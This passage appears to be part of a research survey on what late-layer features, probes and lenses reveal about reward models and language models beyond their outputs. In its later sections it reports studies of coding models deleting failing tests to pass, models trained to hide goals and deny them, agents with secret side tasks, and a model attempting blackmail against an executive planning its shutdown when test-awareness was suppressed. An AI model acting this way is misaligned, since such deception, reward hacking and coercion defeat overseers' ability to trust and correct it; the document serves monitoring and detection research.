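The same neuron also limits how confident the model becomes when text repeats. The researchers gave the model passages of 100 tokens, each twice in a row. On the second pass, the model could copy what it had already seen, so it was much more confident. When the researchers held the neuron to its average activity from the first pass, the entropy of the output fell by up to another 70%. Disabling three attention heads that detect repeated text lowered the neuron's activity almost to its first-pass level.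 An uncertain output can therefore come from weak evidence, or from strong evidence whose effect a neuron like this has reduced.

Sun and colleagues found similar features in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. About 40% of the dense features there lay partly in the ten directions that affect the logits least. The activity of one pair of these features correlated strongly with the entropy of the output. Removing that pair lowered the entropy, but much less when the researchers held the normalisation's scale constant. Other such features had no noticeable effect on entropy, so their role is still unclear.

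Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that adjust the output according to how common each token is in general. If token *i* has frequency *f*ᵢ, adding *a* log *f*ᵢ to its logit multiplies its probability by *f*ᵢ to the power *a*, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. If "the" is 10,000 times as common as "otter" and *a* = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of "the" against "otter" by about 2.5.

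One such neuron, in the last layer of Pythia 410M, makes the model less confident by bringing its output closer to the general frequencies of tokens. Surprisingly, it does this by lowering the probability of common tokens and raising that of rare ones. The researchers infer that the model usually gives common tokens more probability than their frequency justifies, so moving towards those frequencies means lowering it. A lens applied to this neuron's direction would list rare tokens, and an overseer would learn very little about the neuron's role from that list.

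## Do a reward model's final features only restate the reward?

Someone who has every logit of a language model can usually work out its final state. But a reward model outputs one number, which depends on only one direction of its final state. Its late features can therefore carry far more information that is missing from the output than a language model's can. These features also matter more, because developers use reward models to train other models, which can learn to exploit whatever the score wrongly favours.

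### From next tokens to one score

Developers usually start with a language model that has finished pretraining, and often instruction training as well. They remove the unembedding matrix and put a single row of weights *w* in its place. The model reads a prompt and a response together, and the new head turns the final state at the last token into a score:

*r* = *w* · *h* + *b*

The Bradley–Terry loss for a pair of responses, one that people chose and one that they rejected, is

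loss = −log σ(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*))

If the two scores are equal, the loss is about 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the loss is about 0.13. The constant *b* cancels, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the loss, and a score can only be interpreted relative to other scores.

A preference label compares two responses. The same response can win against a bad alternative and lose against a good one, so a single response has no label of its own, and the features in its final state could at most restate its score.

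Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the order people chose, and let *w* be the reward head's weight vector. Gradient descent on the loss pushes the chosen response's final state along (1 − *p*)*w* and the rejected one's along −(1 − *p*)*w*. As in a classifier, this push has no component in directions that the head ignores, so the loss does not directly remove whatever pretraining left there.

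Weight decay could still remove it eventually, as in the theory of neural collapse. But collapse in image classifiers took hundreds of passes through the training data, and reward models are usually trained for only a few. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained their reward model for three passes in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*.

### Two responses with the same score

A sparse autoencoder makes it possible to split a reward into features. If its directions are *d*ᵢ and their activations *a*ᵢ, the reward becomes

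*r* ≈ Σᵢ *a*ᵢ(*w* · *d*ᵢ) + constant

Each feature contributes its activation times its alignment with *w*. Suppose a reward model has a "correct" feature with an alignment of 2 and a "polished" feature with an alignment of 1:

| | Activation in response A | Contribution | Activation in response B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct" (alignment 2) | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "Polished" (alignment 1) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
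| Score | | 4 | | 4 |

Both features are output-aligned, and together they determine the score. But an overseer who sees only that a sound answer and a slick one both scored 4 can't tell which one is sound. If the overseer cares about correctness, both features provide information that the score doesn't.

A language model trained on this reward gains as much from two units of polish as from one unit of correctness, and polish may be much easier to produce. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that real Bradley–Terry models have this problem. In mathematics, they have difficulty learning whether an answer is correct, because that requires checking it, and they rely on proxies such as how detailed the solution is.

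Reward models with several heads partly show the difference between the final features and the reward computed from them. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), each attribute *k* has its own row of weights, *w*ₖ, and its score is *r*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *h*, where *h* is the final state shared by all attributes. Researchers can also add such rows after the reward model is trained. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work that trained regression layers on a finished reward model's hidden states to predict ratings for attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity.

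If those regressions work, the hidden states must contain some information about each attribute. But good responses tend to be good in several ways at once, so a row trained to predict helpfulness might mostly recover the overall score. A fair test would measure how well each row predicts its attribute after controlling for the overall score.

### How late does the preference appear?

*reward-lens* adapts the logit lens to reward models by using *w* in place of the unembedding matrix. For a preferred response A and a worse response B, it computes *w* · (*h*_A − *h*_B) at every layer and finds the depth at which this difference first reaches half its final size.

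The tests used about 695 response pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark where the better response in each pair is known, and two 32-layer reward models built on Llama 8B. One was a Skywork model with a single score. The other, ArmoRM, combines its 19 objectives with weights that depend on the prompt.

| Type of pair | Skywork, average depth | ArmoRM, average depth | ArmoRM, average final difference |
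|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 90% | 78% | 0.10 |
| Helpfulness | 90% | 73% | 0.08 |
| Verbosity | 93% | 68% | 0.05 |
| Correctness | 91% | 64% | 0.02 |

*reward-lens* interprets the Skywork result as a single preference mechanism that forms near the output, and attributes ArmoRM's earlier and more variable depths to its many objectives. The explanation for ArmoRM is doubtful because its depths fall in exactly the same order as the final differences, a pattern that noise could produce. If two responses end up only 0.02 apart, the difference counts as half formed once it reaches 0.01, and a random fluctuation in an early layer can do that. The lens also used the plain average of ArmoRM's 19 rows, which isn't the weighting the model applies to any particular prompt.

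The late depth is more consistent for Skywork, but it may be due more to the lens than to the model. Like the logit lens, this lens can miss what a middle layer represents in coordinates that differ from the final layer's. A separate probe at each layer would test this, or a lens with a fitted map, such as the tuned lens.

### Why attribution and patching disagree

The residual stream is a sum, so if we treat the final normalisation as fixed, the score also splits exactly into one contribution from each attention and feed-forward layer. In both models, the last feed-forward layer was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness. In Skywork, the last few feed-forward layers dominated in almost every pair.

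Patching ranked the components very differently from attribution. For one pair of each type, *reward-lens* replaced each of the 64 components' activity on the preferred response with its activity on the worse one, then measured how much the score changed. The rank correlation between a component's attribution and its patching effect averaged −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward layer had the largest attribution, 5.6, but patching late feed-forward layers had almost no effect. Patching the first feed-forward layer changed the score by 30.

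The paper's explanation is redundancy, with parallel paths making up for a late layer's missing contribution. That can't be right for the last feed-forward layer, because no later layer can compensate. Apart from the effect of the final normalisation, replacing that layer's output must change the score by the difference between its contributions to the two responses. The explanation may instead be that the attribution included whatever the layer adds to both responses alike. If the layer added 5.6 to one and 5.5 to the other, its attribution would be 5.6 and its patching effect 0.1.

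The large effects in early layers are also hard to interpret. The final rewards in helpfulness pairs differed by 6.4 on average, so a change of 30 is probably much more than the gap between these two responses. Swapping in activity from a response with different words may have disrupted the computation. With only one pair of each type, none of the individual correlations is reliable. The experiment is a good reason not to treat attribution as proof of cause, but it is weak evidence that late layers don't matter.

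*reward-lens* also found directions for six concepts and added each one to Skywork's residual stream in varying amounts. The score changed linearly, by 0.71 to 1.00 per unit added. Each slope is close to 2.9 times the cosine between the concept's direction and *w*. Adding the direction just before the head would give the same constant ratio by simple arithmetic, so the experiment may mostly measure the alignment a second time rather than provide separate causal evidence. "Confidence" and "hedging" also raised the score by similar amounts, although they are nearly opposites, so their directions probably share something more general, such as elaborate wording.

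### Changing the head and nothing else

A better test of what the final state holds is to freeze everything below the head and change only *w*, much as last-layer retraining does for image classifiers. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) did this to make reward models harder to fool.

The dataset contains 1,203 pairs, each with a sound response and a "hacked" one that looks similar but has a specific flaw. For 784 of the pairs, lawyers wrote or revised questions and sound answers about law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each of these answers to introduce a flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing reasoning step or caveat, while keeping its length and structure. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark.

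Eight open reward models, with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters, gave the higher score to the sound response in 68% to 84% of the test pairs. They erred far more often on some flaws. One 3-billion-parameter model scored the sound response higher in only 21% of the pairs where the hacked version had dropped its caveats.

The edit works as follows:

1. For each reward model, choose the three or four professional categories where it does worst on a small training set.
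2. In each category, take the pairs where the model scores the hacked response higher, and average the difference between the hacked and sound final states. This gives one direction per category.
3. Find the part of *w* that lies in the space these directions span, and call it *Pw*.
4. Replace the head with *w* − α*Pw*, choosing the strength α on separate development pairs.

In the example with two equal scores, suppose the "correct" and "polished" directions are perpendicular unit vectors, so that the head's weights on them are (2, 1). If polish is the hacking direction, α = 1 changes the head to (2, 0), and the scores become 3 for the sound response and 1 for the slick one. With α = 1.25, the head becomes (2, −0.25), so polish now lowers the score, and the two scores become 2.75 and 0.25.

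The chosen strength was above 1 for all eight models, so each edit reversed the head's use of these directions rather than removing it. Liu and colleagues report that preference for the sound response rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points in the targeted categories, but the individual results in their main table average 24. The edit also did better in those categories than fine-tuning the reward model on the same kind of pairs.

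This shows that the final states already contained information about which response was sound, and that the score didn't reflect it. If the two final states in each pair had differed only along *w*, any new linear head could only have kept the old order of every pair or reversed them all. The 3-billion-parameter model that did so badly on missing caveats was right on 46% of its targeted pairs, so reversing every answer would have given 54%, whereas the edited head reached 83%.

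The information may not be about soundness itself. GPT-5-mini had rewritten every hacked response in the targeted categories, so the directions could partly detect its rewriting. Results were mixed on the pairs from the existing benchmark, which provide a check on this. Preference for the sound response rose for six of eight models when the hacked answer was off-topic, but fell for four when it was well written but wrong. On RM-Bench, a separate benchmark, seven of the eight improved, though the team had also considered RM-Bench when choosing α. Across all untargeted categories, three models got worse, although the paper's text says that all eight improved.

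Liu and colleagues also tested whether the hacking directions only represent style. They found a style direction by comparing long responses with short ones, and its average cosine with the hacking directions was 0.40. Removing only the style direction lowered preference for the sound response by an average of 0.8 points in the targeted categories. Removing only the part of the hacking directions left after taking out style raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the full directions raised it by 16.7. Style therefore leaves much of the difference unexplained.

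Another of their results is less informative than it seems. The hacked-minus-sound direction had an average cosine with *w* of −0.05 over all the training pairs, and 0.24 over only the pairs that fooled the model. They took this as a sign that the fooled pairs isolate what the model wrongly rewards. But a fooled pair is by definition one whose difference points partly along *w*, so the average over fooled pairs must have a positive cosine.

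### Sorting data by features or by score

An overseer could use late features to find the training examples that most affect some behaviour. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared features with scores on this task, which directly tests whether the features only restate the scores.

They trained two reward models on about 102,000 safety-related comparisons and fitted an SAE at three quarters of the models' depth. For each feature, they compared its total activation on chosen responses, *A*⁺, with its total on rejected ones, *A*⁻:

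*s* = (*A*⁺ − *A*⁻) / (*A*⁺ + *A*⁻ + *C*)

The constant *C* stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest differences, and the team kept 32 that it judged most relevant to safety.

To see whether these features identified the comparisons that teach safety, the team used them to sabotage the data. They flipped the labels of the 5% of pairs in which the features most favoured the chosen response, and trained a new reward model. For comparison, they flipped the 5% with the largest difference in reward, or a random 5%. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter model on RewardBench:

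| How the team chose the pairs | Safety accuracy | Chat accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No flipped labels | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| At random | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| By difference in reward | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| By safety features | 75.1% | 90.5% |

Both targeted methods harmed safety, but the reward-based one also ruined the model's judgement of ordinary chat. A large gap in reward shows that one response is much better but not in what way, and the features supplied that information. They were among the features that differed most between chosen and rejected responses, so even features closely tied to the preference labels can provide information that the score lacks.

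The comparison also favored the features over the score because GPT-4o chose the features by reading the text that activated them. A classifier that sorted pairs by their text alone might have done as well. Removing bad training pairs is a more useful application, but the differences there were much smaller. In the larger model, the feature-based method reached at best 96.5% safety accuracy, compared with 95.4% for the best reward-based result.

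### When a harmless edit flips the preference

A score also doesn't show whether something trivial has changed it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) collected pairs of responses that a reward model had ranked correctly, then altered them without changing their substance. One method had GPT-4o paraphrase the words that most affected the score. Another added a sentence to the better response warning that it might be harmful, and one to the worse response saying it was helpful and safe. On Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, paraphrasing reversed 41% of a Llama-based Skywork model's correct preferences, and the added sentences reversed 36%.

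After such a reversal, the two scores look like those for any other preference, so the team trained a classifier to recognise the altered pairs from layer-12 activations instead. For paraphrases, the classifier was right 95% of the time with SAE features but only 51% with the raw activations, compared with 50% for guessing.

The raw activations contain the information despite the 51% result, because the SAE computes its features from them. The team averaged both the raw activations and the SAE features over all the tokens in a response. SAE activations can't be negative, so a feature that is active on one odd word still raises the average. In the raw activations, the same signal can cancel out against the other words. The result therefore suggests that averaging raw activations is a poor way to look for this information.

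The classifier may also have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style, because it compared altered pairs with the originals rather than with paraphrases that left the preference unchanged. When Claude wrote the paraphrases, accuracy fell from 95% to 73%. That is still well above chance, so the features seem to carry over to some extent.

Detecting a reversal turned out to be much easier than undoing it. The team froze the reward model and trained a small correction, which they added to its score:

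corrected score = *r* + *u* · LayerNorm(*z*) + *c*

Here *z* holds the response's SAE features, and *u* and *c* are learned. In the Skywork model, this restored 81% of the preferences that the added sentences had reversed, but only 21% of those that paraphrasing had reversed. So an overseer might learn from the features that a score is suspect, but not which response is better.

The advantage of SAE features for detection held at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28, with slightly better results in the earlier layers. So the signal is present in late layers but isn't specific to them.

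### Does the reward need the last layers?

Zhang and colleagues built a reward model that has no late layers at all. They trained an SAE on activations from halfway through Llama 3, removed every layer after that point, and attached the reward head directly to the SAE's features:

*r* = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢ

This sum is exact, but splitting an ordinary reward model's score leaves an error wherever the SAE reconstructs the final state imperfectly. During preference training, the SAE stayed frozen while the layers below it and the head's weights changed.

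The version built on Llama 3 8B, which kept about half of that model, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional Skywork reward model that used all the layers. The score fell to 68.4 when a random layer of the same size replaced the trained SAE. A good reward therefore doesn't require the last half of a language model, which makes it less likely that preferences can only form at 90% depth. But the experiment doesn't show what the last half of an ordinary reward model does, because the lower layers had adapted to working without the later ones.

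Many of the features have plausible names. Features named for calculations and programming raised the score, and those named for offensive language and dangerous advice lowered it. But GPT-4o wrote these names from examples, and they can be misleading. A feature it described as "ethical considerations" was also active on a polite offer to answer further questions. If that feature raises a score, an overseer can't tell from the name whether the response showed concern for ethics or was just polite.

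Smaller preference models can rely on crude features. In one built on GPT-J, SAE features for URLs and for "I don't know" lowered the reward, while features for an exchange of thanks raised it. Appending "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France increased its reward. In some cases, removing the features involved closed only part of the gap in reward, so they didn't fully account for the preference.

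SAE features were also harder to interpret in that model's later layers, and the reconstructions were worse. SAEs assume that information is stored as a sum of a few separate features, which may not be true late in a reward model. The other SAE experiments on reward models mostly used layers between a third and three quarters of the way through. *reward-lens* proposes splitting the reward into SAE features, but lists this as future work. There is good evidence that reward models contain more than their score, but still little evidence about which named features reach the final state.

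### Values that no preference label supplied

A reward model's scores depend partly on the language model it started as. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading reward models on prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer, and the paper then compared the ranks of words from a psychological word list.

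Models built on Llama ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "freedom", higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, and words about communion, such as "love" and "friends", lower. When the prompts asked for the worst thing instead, the pattern reversed.

The same difference was already present in the language models' own next-token probabilities. To find where two models differ most, Christian and colleagues scored each token by

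½(*p*_Gemma + *p*_Llama) × (log *p*_Llama − log *p*_Gemma)

The log ratio measures how much more probable the token is under Llama than under Gemma, and the average probability stops tokens that are very unlikely under both models from dominating the list. If Llama gave a token a probability of 0.4 and Gemma gave it 0.1, the score would be 0.25 × ln 4, or about 0.35. For the prompt about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score in the shared vocabulary, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models that the team compared.

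To rule out differences in training, the researchers built their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings. On about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed for roughly the first third of training, but never closed. Both models had the same labels, so the labels can't explain the remaining difference.

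In runs on another dataset, more data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, but largely removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A model built on Qwen still differed from both after that many. Two reward models from another group showed a large gap even after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training deliberately preserved the language model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its values too. Christian and colleagues trained their own models with LoRA, which learns small additions to the weights instead of changing them all. Full fine-tuning might remove more of the bias with the same data.

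These biases are strong evidence that preference labels don't determine everything a reward model responds to. They aren't evidence of information hidden from the output, because the team measured them in the models' scores and didn't examine internal features. An overseer could find the same bias from the scores alone, but only by thinking to test the model on love and freedom.

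## What can an overseer learn from late features that the output does not say?

Once an overseer has seen the output, two rates determine how much a feature improves their estimate of something they care about.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of which are lies that nobody can spot by reading them. The overseer should estimate a 10% chance that any one answer is a lie. A late feature that is active whenever the model answers "yes" is active whether the answer is honest or not, so it doesn't change that estimate.

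Suppose a feature in a middle layer is active on 80% of 100 lies and 5% of 900 honest answers. It flags 80 lies and 45 honest answers, so a flagged answer has a 64% chance (80/125) of being a lie. Among the other 875 answers, only 20 are lies, about 2%.

The same calculation works with odds:

odds of a lie after a flag = odds before × (share of lies flagged / share of honest answers flagged)

Here, a flag from the feature raises the odds that an answer is a lie from 1:9 to 16:9. To isolate what the feature adds beyond the output, the overseer has to compare lies and honest answers that have the same output. If the feature flags both equally often, the overseer learns nothing new from a flag.

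The result depends heavily on how common lies are. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were lies, the same feature would flag 8 lies and about 50 honest answers, so a flagged answer would have a 14% chance of being a lie.

Researchers often report a single score instead, the AUC (or AUROC), which is the probability that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5. A probe with a high AUC can still miss many lies. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

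### When the output settles the matter

When a test reveals a bug, a coding model can make the test suite pass by fixing the program or by deleting the test. Deleting the test is a form of reward hacking, and a careful reader of the finished files can usually detect it.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ways to detect reward hacking automatically. They gave Qwen3-8B programming problems and told it to make the tests pass by any means. It could edit the tests in one version but not in the other. GPT-5.4 labelled most of the 173,561 attempts after reading the files and test results, and a simple rule labelled the rest.

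| What the monitor uses | AUC, editable tests | AUC, read-only tests | AUC, all problems | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 simple features of the final files | 0.991 | 0.973 | 0.985 | 1 ms |
| Activations from two layers | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.987 | 3 ms |
| Simple features and several activation scores | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 8 ms |
| Qwen3-8B reading the text as a judge | 0.672 | 0.995 | 0.785 | 36 ms |

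Combining the activations with the 22 simple features gave a higher AUC than the features alone, so the activations added information to those features. But they can't add anything to GPT-5.4's judgments, because those judgments supplied the labels. An overseer who can have GPT-5.4 read every attempt doesn't need activations to predict its judgments.

The activations are still useful because they take little extra compute and are available early. The network already computes them as it writes, so a monitor can score an unfinished answer. When the model had written 75% of its last turn, the two-layer monitor already had an AUC of 0.949. However, Jiang and colleagues measured progress through the turn rather than the time before the shortcut began, so the shortcut may already have been in the text by then.

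The two layers were 18 and 24 of 36, so this isn't evidence about the last layers in particular. A last-layer feature could also help warn an overseer early about the whole answer, but it gives almost no warning about the next token.

### Why did the model give this answer?

A model asked to name the capital of France without using the word "Paris" may still answer "Paris". An overseer can see from the output that the model didn't follow the instruction, but not why.

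Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested 2,500 prompts of this kind on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. The forbidden word appeared in 5% of answers when the model would have given it a probability below 20% without the ban, and in 44% when that probability was at least 80%.

Rana then compared failures and successes among the prompts with the highest initial probabilities. Without the ban, the forbidden word's average probability was about the same in both groups, 0.94 and 0.93. With the ban, it fell to 0.86 in the failures and 0.22 in the successes. The logit lens showed almost no difference between the groups until the last six layers. There, the feed-forward layers promoted the forbidden word more strongly in failures, and attention suppressed it less.

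Patching supports this account. Rana copied activations from a run without the ban into a run with it. In successes, patching late layers raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38, while patching early layers had no effect. So in this case, the late layers contain the evidence about which influence determined the output.

An overseer who can see token probabilities can get some of that evidence without looking inside the model, by running the prompt with and without the ban and comparing the probabilities. In 27% of failures, the ban made the forbidden word more likely. Examining the late layers also shows where the change happened and which components caused it.

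The same study has a good example of an explanation that fails the added-information test, namely that the model used a forbidden word because it attended more to that word than to "Do not". This attention pattern appeared in 90% of failures but also in 93% of successes, so an overseer can learn almost nothing from it about whether the instruction will fail.

### Answers that change in the late layers

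Sometimes a middle layer yields a better answer than the model's output. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 examples of a classification task with systematically wrong labels, such as "negative" for every positive film review. They then asked for the label of a new text and used the logit lens to read an answer from each layer.

In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, examples with right and wrong labels led to similar accuracy in the early layers. The results split between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset. The team then removed parts of the network after layer 16:

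| What they removed from GPT-J | Accuracy after wrong examples | Accuracy after correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| All late layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Late attention only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Late feed-forward layers only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Late attention therefore caused most of the damage. Halawi and colleagues found five attention heads that attended to the labels of similar examples and made those labels more likely. Removing these heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between right and wrong examples, averaged over 14 datasets, although the team had chosen them using only a separate toy task. An overseer who saw that these heads were active would learn that the answer came from the examples rather than the new text.

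Treating the middle-layer answer as the model's real opinion would be a mistake, because these models learned to continue text, and repeating the pattern in a prompt is often the right way to do that. The improvement was also much smaller in GPT-2 XL (2.7 percentage points) and GPT-NeoX (0.9). When the examples in the prompt were correct, GPT-J did slightly worse without its late layers, so an overseer who always preferred layer 16 would sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

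Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) describe a similar conflict in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, which studies how models count letters. They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models questions such as how many times "p" appears in "apple". The models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing among 1, 2 and 3. But linear probes at the last token of the word recovered the count with over 80% accuracy in most layers, including when the model's answer was wrong.

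An overseer can learn from the probes that the model's failure wasn't due to missing information. The overseer doesn't need them to find out how many times "p" appears, since anyone can count the letters in the prompt. Probe accuracy depended on position in the prompt as well as depth in the model. In Qwen2.5-3B, it fell below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer.

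Datta and colleagues conclude that the last two layers suppress the correct count, mainly because the gap between the probabilities of the model's answer and the correct answer grew sharply in those layers. But they measured this gap only for wrong answers, where the model's answer must end up more probable than the correct one. The gap would therefore grow even if no layer made the correct answer less probable. Patching gave some separate support, because restoring one final-layer attention head's activations from a prompt with the correct count made that count less likely.

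### The same denial can be true or false

In these examples, an overseer could check the answer against the prompt. That isn't possible when a model denies having a hidden goal, because the same denial can be honest from one model and a lie from another.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) tested two models, one of which had been trained to pursue a goal that both denied having. A probe distinguished the false denials from the true ones with an AUC of 0.995 when the models' written reasoning was removed.

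The probe was trained on 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a statement that earlier text showed to be false, such as an assistant claiming to have answered accurately when it hadn't. These falsehoods are very different from denials of hidden goals, so the probe couldn't have learned from labelled examples of such denials.

The team tested eight models with hidden goals, comparing each model's denials of its actual goal with its denials of goals it didn't have. The AUC was at least 0.90 for five models, just over 0.80 for two and 0.63 for one. One of the eight models steered enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company and denied doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials. When the prompt described the user as a free-tier customer, for whom the model behaved normally, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model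 may not represent itself as having the goal in that setting. An overseer who tested only free accounts could miss the goal.

A simpler measurement did about as well as the probe on these eight models. After each denial, the team asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying a lie. This had a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The model's output probabilities therefore contained the information missing from the text of the denial. An overseer who can ask a follow-up question and see those probabilities may gain little from the probe here.

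The probes were more useful for monitoring agents that had secret side tasks. On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, and the best monitor that read only the agents' actions had 0.977. On two benchmarks, with a 1% false alarm rate, one probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after a side task began than a text monitor did. The text monitors didn't see the agents' written reasoning, and providers blocked many requests to some of the strongest monitors, so the comparison doesn't show that probes beat the best possible text monitor.

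The *AgentDecept* result is a reason to take that caveat seriously. The agent was Gemini, but the researchers replayed its transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed that model's activations. The probe reached an AUC of 0.979 without any access to Gemini's internals, using only what GLM had extracted from the text.

### Which layers do deception probes use?

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained several deception probes on Llama 3.3 70B. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that the team trained the probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested them on cases where the model deceived without being told to. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), these cases included hiding insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. Logistic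 regression was the best method for distinguishing deceptive responses from unrelated text.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, rebuilt three of these probes and several from other groups. For each one, they chose the earliest layer with the highest score on held-out examples from its training data. This was usually somewhere in the middle of the network.

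Two of the Apollo probes were exceptions. The procedure selected layers 4 and 5 out of 80 for them, so the team used layers 22 and 36 instead, which did better on a separate role-play test. One of these probes was trained on statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. An early layer probably contains enough information to identify the wording of that instruction, which would explain how a probe there could score highly without detecting deception.

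*Telling FIBS* probed six layers between 30% and 90% of the way through the model. That range includes fairly late layers, but the main results don't separate them from the earlier ones. None of this work shows that signs of deception disappear in the last tenth of a network, because researchers have mostly looked at earlier layers.

### Probes can restate their own labels

A probe can reproduce the assumptions behind its training labels, even though it doesn't copy the model's output. If every dishonest example in the training set also breaks an instruction, a probe can learn to detect broken instructions instead of dishonesty and still score perfectly.

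von Klinski and colleagues tested for this by making truth and obedience conflict. They asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting instruction, and the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. On Llama 3.3 70B, every earlier probe did worse than chance at ranking the correct answers as more truthful, except for one that did far worse than chance on two of the team's other tests.

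They also had models play characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther. They defined a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fits the character. When only the false answers came after a flat-earth prompt, one of the Apollo probes had an AUC of 0.862. When they put the true answers after the same prompt, its AUC fell to 0.438. The probe had apparently relied on the difference between prompts, which the overseer could already see.

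Better training data helped a lot. A probe trained on examples where truth conflicted with instructions reached 0.976 on the same test. But other misleading cues probably remain untested. On Gemma 4, an earlier probe passed all three of the team's tests for misleading cues almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

The definition of the label can matter as much as the examples. Suppose a coding model attempts a shortcut by deleting a failing test, but the shortcut doesn't work because another test still fails. Jiang and colleagues trained some monitors to detect any attempt and others to detect only successful ones. When the model could edit the tests, monitors trained on success had AUCs of 0.133 to 0.650 for detecting attempts. Monitors trained on attempts did far better. Monitors that used only text showed the same difference,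 so using activations did not make up for a label that missed the behaviour of interest.

Even a probe that detects deception may not identify what causes it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* reports that being able to detect deception does not guarantee being able to control it. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and looked for another. They found about 20 directions that encoded deception in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in one with 14 billion, so a successful probe may have found only one of many signals that accompany deception.

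### What the Jacobian lens found in audits

The Jacobian lens doesn't need labels for deception, because it lists words that an activation tends to make the model produce. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used it to audit a model with a known hidden objective. Other researchers had trained this model to believe that reward models have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model had learned to cater to those biases and hide that it did.

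The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens at the start of the misaligned model's responses, even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective, or when the logit lens was applied to the misaligned model. A correct multiplication gives no hint of such an objective, so this is a clear case of a feature revealing something the output does not. But the readings came from the middle layers, before the final layers switch to representing the next token.

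It is harder to say how well the method would work on an unfamiliar model. The auditors knew the objective, so they knew which two words to count. They also compared only two models. More prompts make the difference between those two more certain but don't show how often "reward" or "bias" appears in harmless models.

In a second audit, Gurnee and colleagues examined four versions of a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" in every version except the clean baseline. One of those three versions had only read documents about cheating and hadn't yet had the reinforcement training that taught the model to cheat, so the words could reflect knowledge about cheating as well as an intention to cheat. Still, they became more common after the model learned to cheat and less common after safety training,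 so they followed the behaviour to some extent.

The lens also showed reactions that the model didn't express. The team asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no obvious right answer, then started its response with the option it had rejected. The token "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. An overseer could learn the model's preference by asking directly, as the researchers had, but the lens added evidence of a conflict in a response that read like ordinary agreement.

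In another test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it a chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Before it wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for words related to testing, it attempted blackmail in 13. The model's written reasoning mentioned a test in 71% of the normal runs, so the lens wasn't needed to discover that it suspected one. The intervention showed that this suspicion was partly why it behaved well.

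### Descriptions in plain language

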